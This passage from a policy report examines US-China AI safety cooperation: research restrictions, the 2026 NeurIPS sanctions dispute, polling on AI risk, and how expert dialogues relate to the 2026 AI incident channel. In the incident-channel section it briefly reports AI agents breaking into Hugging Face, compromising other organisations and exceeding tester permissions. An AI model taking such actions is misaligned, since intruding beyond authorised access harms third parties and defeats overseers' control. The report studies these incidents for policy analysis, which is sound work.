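In the three statistical studies, Jia and colleagues blame the NIH investigations, Aghion and colleagues blame the China Initiative, and Flynn and colleagues blame perceived hostility. All of these began or grew worse at about the same time, so their effects are very difficult to separate using papers published afterwards. If the China Initiative caused most of the damage, its end in 2022 should have allowed some recovery. If the cause was a general feeling of being unwelcome, ending one programme would do much less, and new measures such as the Pentagon's 2026 audits could renew that feeling even among scientists they do not cover.

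### Students, and where AI researchers go

The number of Chinese students in the United States fell 29%, from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education's annual census. Restrictions cannot explain all of the drop. The pandemic stopped most travel for a time, Chinese universities have improved, and many of the students no longer coming are undergraduates, whom the 2020 order on military links doesn't cover.

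Doctoral students matter most for research. Flynn and colleagues estimate that rising tensions made Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and made those who did come 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating.

Together these figures suggest that the United States loses far more researchers before they arrive than after they graduate. Of a hypothetical 1,000 Chinese students who would have started doctorates without the tensions, 800 would have stayed afterwards. With the tensions, 850 start. If the chance of staying falls by 4%, from 80% to about 77%, about 653 stay. That is 147 fewer researchers, 120 of whom never came. This assumes that the students who were put off would have been as likely to stay as the others.

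Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, calls the American ability to attract foreign students and keep many of them through their most productive years a "capture effect". Simon argues that Washington usually asks whether American universities trained China's talent, and overlooks how much of that talent worked for the United States. NBER's *Measuring Academic Productivity of Chinese-American Collaboration* summarises a study by Qingnan Xie and Richard Freeman of English-language articles in 21 physical sciences, published in 2018. They found that Chinese-born researchers contributed significantly to the quantity and quality of research in both countries, whether they were in the United States or had returned to China.

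Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers already established in America have stayed. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. New arrivals could still have fallen, because people who already had good jobs in America in 2019 had more reason to stay than students in China have to come.

The evidence of such a fall in AI is only anecdotal. The professor at the public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University have become very hard to find. American visa policy might be responsible, but students might also be staying for better opportunities in China, such as well-paid jobs at AI companies. Chinese companies also recruit in the United States. KrASIA reports that ByteDance was a leading sponsor of NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025 and had a recruiting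 booth there.

### Do the findings apply to AI safety?

Some of these effects should be weaker in AI safety than in biomedicine, because much of AI safety funding comes from private foundations and companies. Federal agencies therefore have less power over the field than the NIH has over a cancer laboratory. A computer scientist who is afraid to apply for a federal grant has a better chance of finding other funding in AI than in most sciences, though private funders may also avoid partners in China.

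AI researchers tend to post their papers publicly online. A safety researcher who loses a partner in Shanghai can still read that partner's papers and usually run the same open-weight models. The biomedical scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed had lost access to laboratories and equipment, which can't be shared online. AI researchers are more likely to lose informal knowledge, such as which experiments failed.

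AI safety is also a young field, and few people worked on it before 2018. Jia et al. and Aghion et al. compared scientists who had partners in a given country before that year with those who had partners elsewhere, but AI safety has few partnerships that old to study. Restrictions may instead have stopped new partnerships from forming, which a study of existing ones would miss.

Some effects of the restrictions could be stronger in AI safety than in other fields. Only a few groups in China lead research on frontier safety, so if two or three American laboratories decide that contact with them is too risky, much of the joint work could disappear. AI also attracts more suspicion than most sciences because of its military uses. And the supply of doctoral students matters at least as much to AI safety as to biology, since university research in both fields depends on them.

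The direction of the effect is therefore fairly easy to guess, but its size is not. The 8–11% loss of productivity should not be applied to AI safety, because it is an average across many sciences for researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, most of whom have never worked in the field.

### Five days in March 2026

The NeurIPS dispute shows that a few lines in a conference handbook can directly affect AI research, including safety research. It began with two American sanctions lists that are easy to confuse.

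Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs, are people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business at all. The Treasury Department also imposes narrower sanctions on organisations that are not SDNs, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Both are on a list of companies that the government links to China's military, and Americans may not invest in their shares. The Treasury's online search tool covers both kinds of list, so a name in its results is not necessarily an SDN.

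The dispute developed quickly:

- **Monday 23 March:** NeurIPS published its handbook for 2026. It said that the conference could not accept or publish papers from SDNs or anyone it reasonably believed to be affiliated with them, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, a report from Chinese state media. But the handbook linked to the Treasury's broader search tool, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains.
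- **Wednesday 25 March:** The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended conferences and journals if NeurIPS did not correct the policy.
- **Thursday 26 March:** The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott and announced plans to drop NeurIPS from its own list. The China Society of Image and Graphics objected too.
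- **Friday 27 March:** The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national federation of scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said that papers accepted there would not count as representative work in its own evaluations. The same day, NeurIPS apologised and changed the policy.

In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a government tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required. It blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to exceed its legal obligations. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes SDNs but explicitly accepts papers from organisations under the narrower sanctions, so Huawei's researchers could submit after all.

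It is believable that the rule was a mistake. The original wording referred only to SDNs, which would be an odd way to draft a deliberate ban on Huawei. The organisers also don't seem to be experts on sanctions, since even the corrected rule wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department. But a mistake does not explain why they fixed it in four days. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog, partly attributes the speed to China's leverage. In 2025 Tsinghua replaced Google as the conference's top contributor of papers. NeurIPS also needs thousands of volunteers to review submissions, so a boycott by Chinese reviewers would have hurt it even if Chinese authors had kept submitting.

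The law may not require everything in the corrected rule. NeurIPS counts peer review, editing and publishing as services that it may not provide to an SDN. According to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the sanctions office said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting were permissible, though substantial rewriting or co-authoring with a sanctioned party might not be. Caixin labels that timeline as AI-generated, and the guidance may not apply to every kind of sanction. A conference run by academics has good reason to read the rules cautiously, because the foundation would be penalized if it guessed wrong.

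### What remained of the boycott

CAST kept its funding ban after the apology. It issued a second statement within days, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. Money set aside for the conference would go to other international conferences or to projects in China. Researchers could still attend using their own money or other funding. CAST also said it would respect each researcher's decision about where to publish and would not treat it as a political or moral matter.

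The rule on evaluations became somewhat milder. CAST would continue to recognise papers from 2025 and earlier automatically. Researchers could apply for recognition of their 2026 papers, and CAST would follow the judgement of the relevant scientific society. It left the rules for 2027 and later undecided. Universities and other employers could still count the papers however they liked. The Wire China reported in April that CAST would not count 2026 papers as academic achievements, which is stricter than what CAST had said.

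Some Chinese researchers nonetheless seem to have understood the ban in the stricter way. A scientist who had helped run the review process told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would be considered "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was still undecided and had co-authors in several regions and companies, each with different constraints. An American can therefore lose a joint paper because of a boycott in China, even if the American has no objection to the conference. Young scientists could not be sure that future employers would accept CAST's statement that publishing at NeurIPS carried no political meaning.

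In the longer term, the dispute may also lead Chinese researchers to prefer conferences at home. In the weeks after it, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive, according to a scientist involved in one of the conferences. If Chinese researchers do come to prefer them, American safety researchers will have fewer chance meetings with them, which is how many collaborations begin. However, building a conference with the standing of NeurIPS would take years, and the Chinese bodies already wanted stronger domestic conferences before March 2026.

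Chinese researchers did not leave NeurIPS altogether. NeurIPS lists people from Peking University and Ant Group among its 2026 organisers. Ant Group's representative co-chairs the track for evaluations and datasets, where much safety research appears. Liu Tie-Yan, a computer scientist who used to work at Microsoft Research Asia, is the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易. An invitation to one eminent scientist shows that the organisers want good relations with China, but it is weak evidence of how many Chinese students and young researchers will attend.

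The conference runs from 6 to 12 December 2026 in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Attendance figures were not yet available in early December. The number of papers submitted from China would be a better measure of the boycott's effect than attendance, because authors had to decide by May whether to submit, before most of them had to worry about travel. A fall in Chinese attendance could also be due to the journey, cost and visa, which all differ from the previous year's.

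The CCF had downgraded another AI conference, IJCAI, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to its 2026 meeting than anyone else, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. Many of them could not attend because of visa problems, which American rules did not cause, since the meeting was in Germany. The comparison with NeurIPS is imperfect, because a downgrade is milder than a call for a boycott and Chinese researchers had less reason to be angry with IJCAI. Still, if NeurIPS follows the same pattern, Australian visa decisions will affect who comes to Sydney more than Chinese scientific societies will.

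## Does cooperation or rivalry change what the public understands about AI risk?

Nobody has shown that scientific cooperation between China and the United States changes what either public believes about AI risk. People in both countries generally want AI regulated, and most Americans tell pollsters they would rather work with China on AI's dangers than race against it. But answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and pollsters have hardly measured what people know about the risks. The experiment that came closest to testing whether talk of a race with China changes opinions dates from 2018 and included only Americans.

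### Knowledge, worry and support for cooperation

People can know about a risk without worrying about it, and can worry about it without wanting a rival's help. An American might know that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but think better engineering will solve the problem. Another might never have heard of the incident but fear AI so much that they want America to develop it before China does.

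Older Americans worry more about AI than younger ones but are also more likely to want to treat China as a rival, so polls need to ask about worry and support for cooperation separately. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns on AI, 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 56% of older people think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of people under 30. In a September 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of voters aged 65 and over said America should treat China as a rival in AI, compared with 15% of those under 30, according to China Review News, a Hong Kong news agency. The polls had different samples, so they can't show how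 many individuals hold both views, but worry about AI clearly does not lead automatically to support for working with China.

Pollsters rarely test knowledge of AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic. People who got all three right were more likely to support regulation, but someone could answer them all without having heard of loss of control. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) relied on people's own ratings of their familiarity with AI. Those who felt more familiar with it cared more about American leadership, but were neither more nor less worried about China leading.

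Pew asked 3,488 Americans which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. The answers only partly measure knowledge, because American companies have the most capable models but China publishes more research. Still, the third who were not sure probably know little about what Chinese and American scientists have agreed on.

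### The same questions in both countries

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries, including China and the United States, in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, it must have been because of the safety aim itself.

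| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 2,036 | 2,012 |
| Average support for regulating AI, from 1 to 7 | 5.59 | 5.40 |
| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Safety or innovation | Leaned towards safety, but possibly by chance | Safety |
| Government or companies | Government | Government |
| National or international rules | National | No clear preference |
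| Passed an attention check | 69% | 57% |

People in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern to research on trade and the environment, where opinions also reflect a country's competitive position. Rivalry is a plausible explanation, but China and the United States differ from the other countries in many ways, including size. The choice between national and international rules is also weak evidence of attitudes toward bilateral cooperation, because the proposals did not mention the other country. A Chinese respondent could want national rules and still welcome a hotline to Washington for AI accidents.

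Surveys on how people in each country view the other mostly cover one public at a time. *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), a brief on a survey of 2,506 Chinese people in late 2025, reports that 73% see the United States as a threat to China's national security. Yet respondents also placed technological innovation among the areas where the two countries have most to gain from each other, ahead of education and cultural exchange. In an earlier Chinese survey, described in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, only 17% called the United States a friend, but people wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

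Americans have become somewhat friendlier towards China. *Americans Reverse Course*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports that 53% favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China in 2025, a sharp reversal from the year before. Only 23% would ban Chinese researchers from working at American institutions, including 34% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats, according to China Daily, which cites a survey by the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans. The restrictions on researchers therefore seem to go further than most Americans would choose, although banning people differs from banning funding.

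Survey questions about cooperation on AI safety itself are rare in China. A 2024 Jamestown Foundation survey of students at elite Chinese universities found that about 26% expected AI to develop safely no matter how much China and the United States cooperated. These students may one day run laboratories or ministries, but their views are a poor guide to Chinese public opinion.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

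Online surveys in China overrepresent educated people in cities. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese sample, 46% had a high level of education. They gave underrepresented groups more weight, but no Chinese respondent had a weight below 0.75, so highly educated people still made up at least a third of the weighted sample. In China's 2020 census, only about 15% of the population, including children, had been to college. The weights also didn't adjust for whether people lived in a city or a village. Across the seven countries, support for regulation increased with education and income, so the survey's average for Chinese support is probably somewhat too high.

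Chinese respondents may also avoid answers that sound critical of policy. Choosing the government over technology companies is the safe answer, and that preference was stronger in China than in any of the other six countries. It may well be sincere, since Americans also preferred the government, but the survey can't show whether caution influenced the Chinese responses.

Researchers can partly get around this problem with a list experiment. Suppose they show half the respondents three harmless statements, and the other half the same three plus "The government is doing too little about AI risk." Each person says only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.0, about 40% of people agree with the extra statement, but nobody has had to admit it.

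People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to answering habits rather than real enthusiasm. The 0.19-point gap between Chinese and American support for regulation is small enough that these habits could explain all of it. Choices between two proposals avoid this problem, so they are a better basis for comparison than ratings.

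Translation is another problem, because the researchers wrote their questions in English and had them professionally translated. "People's safety" would normally be translated using *anquan*, which also means security. A Chinese respondent who chose it might have been thinking of online fraud or public order, while an American was thinking of an accident. Surveys could reduce the ambiguity by asking how worried people are about a specific event, such as an AI system that keeps running after its operators have tried to shut it down.

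The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* shows that regular parallel polling is possible. It reports that six in ten Chinese people under 30 think their country is the greatest in the world, compared with 39% of young Americans. Adding a few questions about AI accidents to such surveys would be cheap.

### How wording changes what Americans say

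In the September 2026 YouGov poll, 85% of 1,000 registered voters preferred working with China to reduce AI risks over winning the AI race as quickly as possible. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, commissioned the poll with ReThink Media. It ran from 10 to 14 September, while Amodei's call for a slowdown was in the news.

The 85% is probably a poor measure of support for cooperation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll three months earlier, only 55% supported coordinating with America's allies on AI standards, and Americans are unlikely to be much keener on working with China. More likely, many of the 85% were rejecting a reckless race, the only other option they were given.

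Support also falls when a question mentions the possible downsides of cooperation or regulation. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation seemed riskier to 43% and strict rules to 33%, while 23% were unsure. In a survey of 2,702 registered voters a month later, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

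Most Americans evidently want both safety and a lead in AI. Gallup found that 79% think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 9% want the government to put speed ahead of rules on safety and data security. Politicians can therefore cite a poll to support either position. The preference for some regulation is consistent across all these question wordings, but the evidence of support for working with China comes from far fewer questions.

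Measures of worry are also inconsistent. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The question combined two claims, and people tend to agree with statements put to them in this way. The same poll found the youngest voters least concerned about AI. But in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults, according to Global Times' *Real challenge for development of AI in US may be at home*. Young people may be excited about AI and still expect it to do harm, for instance by taking their jobs.

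### Does talk of a race change opinions?

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the most relevant experiment. GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, included it in a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

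- an official of the National Security Council urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk was quoted in an article warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking, in an article with the same warning, called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation included joint work between American and Chinese AI laboratories and common safety standards, so the question was unusually relevant to scientific collaboration.

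Only the article quoting Musk, which warned about shared danger, had a clear effect. It reduced the average level of agreement with military investment by 27%, which does not mean that 27 people in 100 changed their minds. GovAI found no clear rise in support for cooperation with China. The published effects are averages for the whole sample and do not show which groups changed their views.

The patriotic article may have had no effect because all the participants, including those who read no article, had already heard about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people hear about a race for the first time. It also can't show whether the Musk article worked because of what it said or who said it, since the article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war and had no clear effect. Americans also know far more about AI now than they did when the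 experiment ran, four years before ChatGPT.

In 2024, the advocacy group America's New Majority Project asked voters about AI policy, raised the possibility of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points, to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits. Every respondent heard about China, so there was no comparison group, and some may have changed their answer because they thought the pollster expected it. The group's *AI Development* (2024) gives the wording of a related question, which was hardly neutral because it named the "Chinese Communist Party" as the possible leader.

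CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, showed people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before asking whether they supported it. One argument against the treaty was that America's enemies could gain the upper hand. Even so, 74% supported it, down from 81% in 2024. Talk of rivalry can apparently move a substantial minority of Americans towards faster development, but it does not make most of them abandon safety rules or agreements. Nobody seems to have run comparable experiments in China.

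### What people read in the news

News reports often present AI as both a race and a shared danger. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warns that the two countries' race for supremacy could drive humanity "off a cliff". A reader could conclude either that the countries should cooperate or that America should win quickly. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Donald Trump's view that the leading nation in AI "wins" and the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint about American "fearmongering".

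Chinese state media also describe AI as a common danger, but tend to blame the United States for making it worse. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* says AI's risks are inherently shared by all humanity, and accuses people in Washington of exaggerating a "China AI threat" to justify controls on chip exports. When Global Times reported the Bentley–Gallup survey, it presented Americans' fears as a problem for America's AI industry. Readers would have learned that Americans worry about jobs, but little about whether AI is also dangerous in China. But these articles come from the paper's English edition, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese people read.

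Politicians and companies supply much of the arms-race language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China by innovating faster, not by regulating like Europe. The polls suggest that this argument persuades fewer voters than its proponents might hope.

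A few articles can't show how common each way of describing AI is. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of articles from several newspapers and social media platforms in each country, in the original language. Two people should separately record whether each article describes a race, a shared danger, both or neither, so that others can see how often they agree. They could also record whether an article mentions any scientist from the other country, because people can't learn from joint work they never hear about.

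### From a joint statement to a reader's opinion

Scientific cooperation could inform the public in four steps: scientists from both countries publish a statement, journalists report it, readers notice that experts in rival countries agree, and those readers change their own views. Fewer people are reached at each step. Xiao admits in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that expert exchanges "may not attract headlines".

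Coverage can also weaken the message. Reports on the scientists' October 2026 open letter mentioned that Yann LeCun had not signed it. That was fair reporting, but it may have left readers thinking mainly that experts disagree.

Climate researchers have tested the later steps many times. Sander van der Linden and colleagues call the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief" because they think it leads people to accept climate change, worry about it and then support action. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told randomly chosen people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. More than 10,000 people took part.

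The message corrected people's beliefs about how much scientists agree on climate change much more than it changed their own views on the subject. Estimates of scientific agreement rose by almost half a standard deviation, enough to move an average person above about two-thirds of those who had not read the message. Belief in climate change rose by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and the effect on worry was too small to distinguish from chance. The message did not directly increase support for public action. It worked better on people who had not heard it before.

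Suppose a joint AI statement had a similar effect, and that 10% of adults saw a report of it. If half of them noticed that both Chinese and American scientists had signed, and the opinions of that 5% of adults shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, average opinion would shift by only 0.005 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A single statement is therefore unlikely to change public opinion visibly, though repeated statements over years might.

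The climate findings may apply even less well to AI. AI has no sound equivalent of the 97% figure, because experts disagree about the most extreme risks and the people who sign statements are not a random sample of the field. Climate scientists also have decades of measurements, while warnings about loss of control are partly forecasts. If most Americans already consider the risk serious, fewer people are left to persuade.

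Agreement between rivals could be unusually convincing. Readers may suspect American scientists of serving American companies, or Chinese scientists of serving the Chinese state, but those suspicions don't easily explain why both would say the same thing. However, readers may also trust a statement less because people from a rival country signed it. In China, for example, 73% of people regard the United States as a threat.

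### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a joint Chinese-American statement persuades people more than a statement from one country. It would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take one short warning about AI systems that resist being shut down, and assign people in both countries at random to one of four groups:

- no statement
- the warning signed by 20 scientists from their own country
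- the same warning signed by 20 scientists from the other country
- the same warning signed by ten scientists from each.

The researchers would have to keep the text and the number of signatories the same to tell what made the difference. They would measure knowledge with factual questions about the warning, worry with a question about a specific event, and support for cooperation with a choice question that states its drawbacks. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

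To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in each country. The total for each country is about three times the number Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in China. Scientists would have a good reason to publicise their joint work if the joint statement did better than the others in both countries. If it did better in only one, they might prefer to let each side address its own public.

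## Does researchers' cooperation influence the two governments?

Chinese and American experts called for reporting AI incidents and testing models before release well before their governments put either on their agenda. There is little evidence that officials got the ideas from these experts. The governments had other reasons to act, including a new American model's ability to find software flaws and a series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

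### The official record

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

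That November, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each country had its own reasons to follow the policy. The Pentagon had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear review, so the statement changed little in American practice, though it put Xi's agreement on the record.

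The governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026. When Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Beijing confirmed the dialogue a few days later, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported, but its announcement gave no details of the agenda. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The talks took about four months to begin.

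The first session was part of trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent chaired it with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, UDN reports. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before the two presidents met. On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

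In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's official account is vaguer. In it, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to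 Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Bessent's wording also varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". A drone choosing a target would be covered by the first phrase but might not be by the second. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have shown how differently the two countries define autonomous weapons, so an unwritten understanding leaves much unsettled.

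The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time since May at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which could leave little time for AI.

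### How experts can shape policy

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts that influences policy. Peter Haas set out the idea in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). The members have recognised expertise in a subject that governments need to understand. They share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal.

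Haas thought such experts mattered most when governments were uncertain. Officials who do not understand a new danger or what can be done about it will ask people who seem to. Those people then define the problem and narrow the options before any negotiation begins. If some of the experts take government jobs, their ideas can outlast a change of leader. In earlier work on Mediterranean pollution, Haas found that governments in which marine scientists gained influence became the strongest supporters of controls.

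The usual example is the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. At a 1962 conference in London, American and Soviet scientists discussed using sealed, unmanned seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy that he would accept a few such stations, and said the idea came from the Pugwash meeting. Few cases of expert influence are so well documented. Even so, the governments could not agree on inspections, and the test ban treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

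Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Pugwash and similar contacts also helped turn Soviet leaders against missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. But missile defences were expensive and unreliable, so the Soviet leaders might have changed their minds anyway.

The IDAIS scientists partly fit Haas's description, since they share a policy goal and broadly agree on what could go wrong. They fit it least well on shared standards of evidence, because nobody has yet worked out how to prove that a model is safe. Some equally eminent scientists also think the danger is exaggerated. A government could easily use either point to justify ignoring the group.

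Showing that experts influenced an agreement requires finding the idea in their earlier writing, identifying a route from them to the officials, and ruling out any other explanation that works just as well.

### The incident channel

The IDAIS scientists asked for incident reporting as part of an international system in Venice in 2024. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit, Chinese experts made proposals closer to the eventual agreement. Xiao Qian of CISS, the Tsinghua centre, called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" on 12 May. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. Both proposals were in published articles, which don't show what the experts said in any private dialogue. The articles appeared about two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have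 prompted them.

A route to the officials is harder to find. Xiao helps run the dialogue with Brookings, and the head of her centre, Fu Ying, used to be a vice foreign minister, so their views could easily have reached Chinese officials. But the United States proposed the incident channel, so to influence that proposal, the experts' views would also have had to reach Washington. They may have got there through the dialogue's American participants or through Chinese diplomats, but neither route is documented.

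The American side also includes former officials, such as Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023. He wrote *Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue* with Ryan Hass of Brookings a month before the Geneva talks. But Kahl served under Biden, and Trump's officials proposed the channel.

Those officials also did not need AI researchers to learn about hotlines, since the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963. American and Chinese officers have discussed accidents at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since 1998. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, uses that agreement as the model for a standing AI dialogue, with shared definitions, rules for notifying each other and reviews after an incident. The proposal is undated but mentions an official meeting expected "this month". That could be the September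 or the November meeting, so the proposal may have come too late to influence the September agreement.

The incidents themselves probably best explain the timing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several from that summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and models from Google and Moonshot also went beyond what their testers had allowed. A government that had seen these incidents would want to be able to call the other, even if it had read nothing by Xiao.

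Experts may still have helped by explaining beforehand why such an incident could be dangerous. Xiao had warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If officials knew that argument when the break-ins began, they would have understood the purpose of a channel more quickly. Haas describes this kind of influence, but it is the hardest to detect because officials rarely say who first made them worry about something.

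The wording of the September agreement shows little sign of experts' work. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the real questions are whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. His examples of possible incidents were a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash, which the governments might handle very differently.

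People close to the Chinese negotiators wanted to settle such details in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media. They hoped to discuss which risks count as major and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. The article also calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. Its sources included core participants in the Track II dialogue, so at least one state-linked outlet had sources in both groups.

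Chinese and American researchers have worked for years on the first of these questions, how to classify risks. If the governments adopted a definition from the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the existence of a channel, because officials would be unlikely to arrive at the same wording independently.

### Testing before release

The IDAIS scientists called for safety tests before release at their Shanghai meeting in July 2025. A year later MacCarthy and Schonander recommended that officials share their testing protocols, red-teaming methods and other ways of assessing a model before its release. Bessent's speech in November used very similar language. Brookings published their article and also hosts the American side of the Track II dialogue. These connections suggest, but do not prove, that Bessent was following Brookings's advice.

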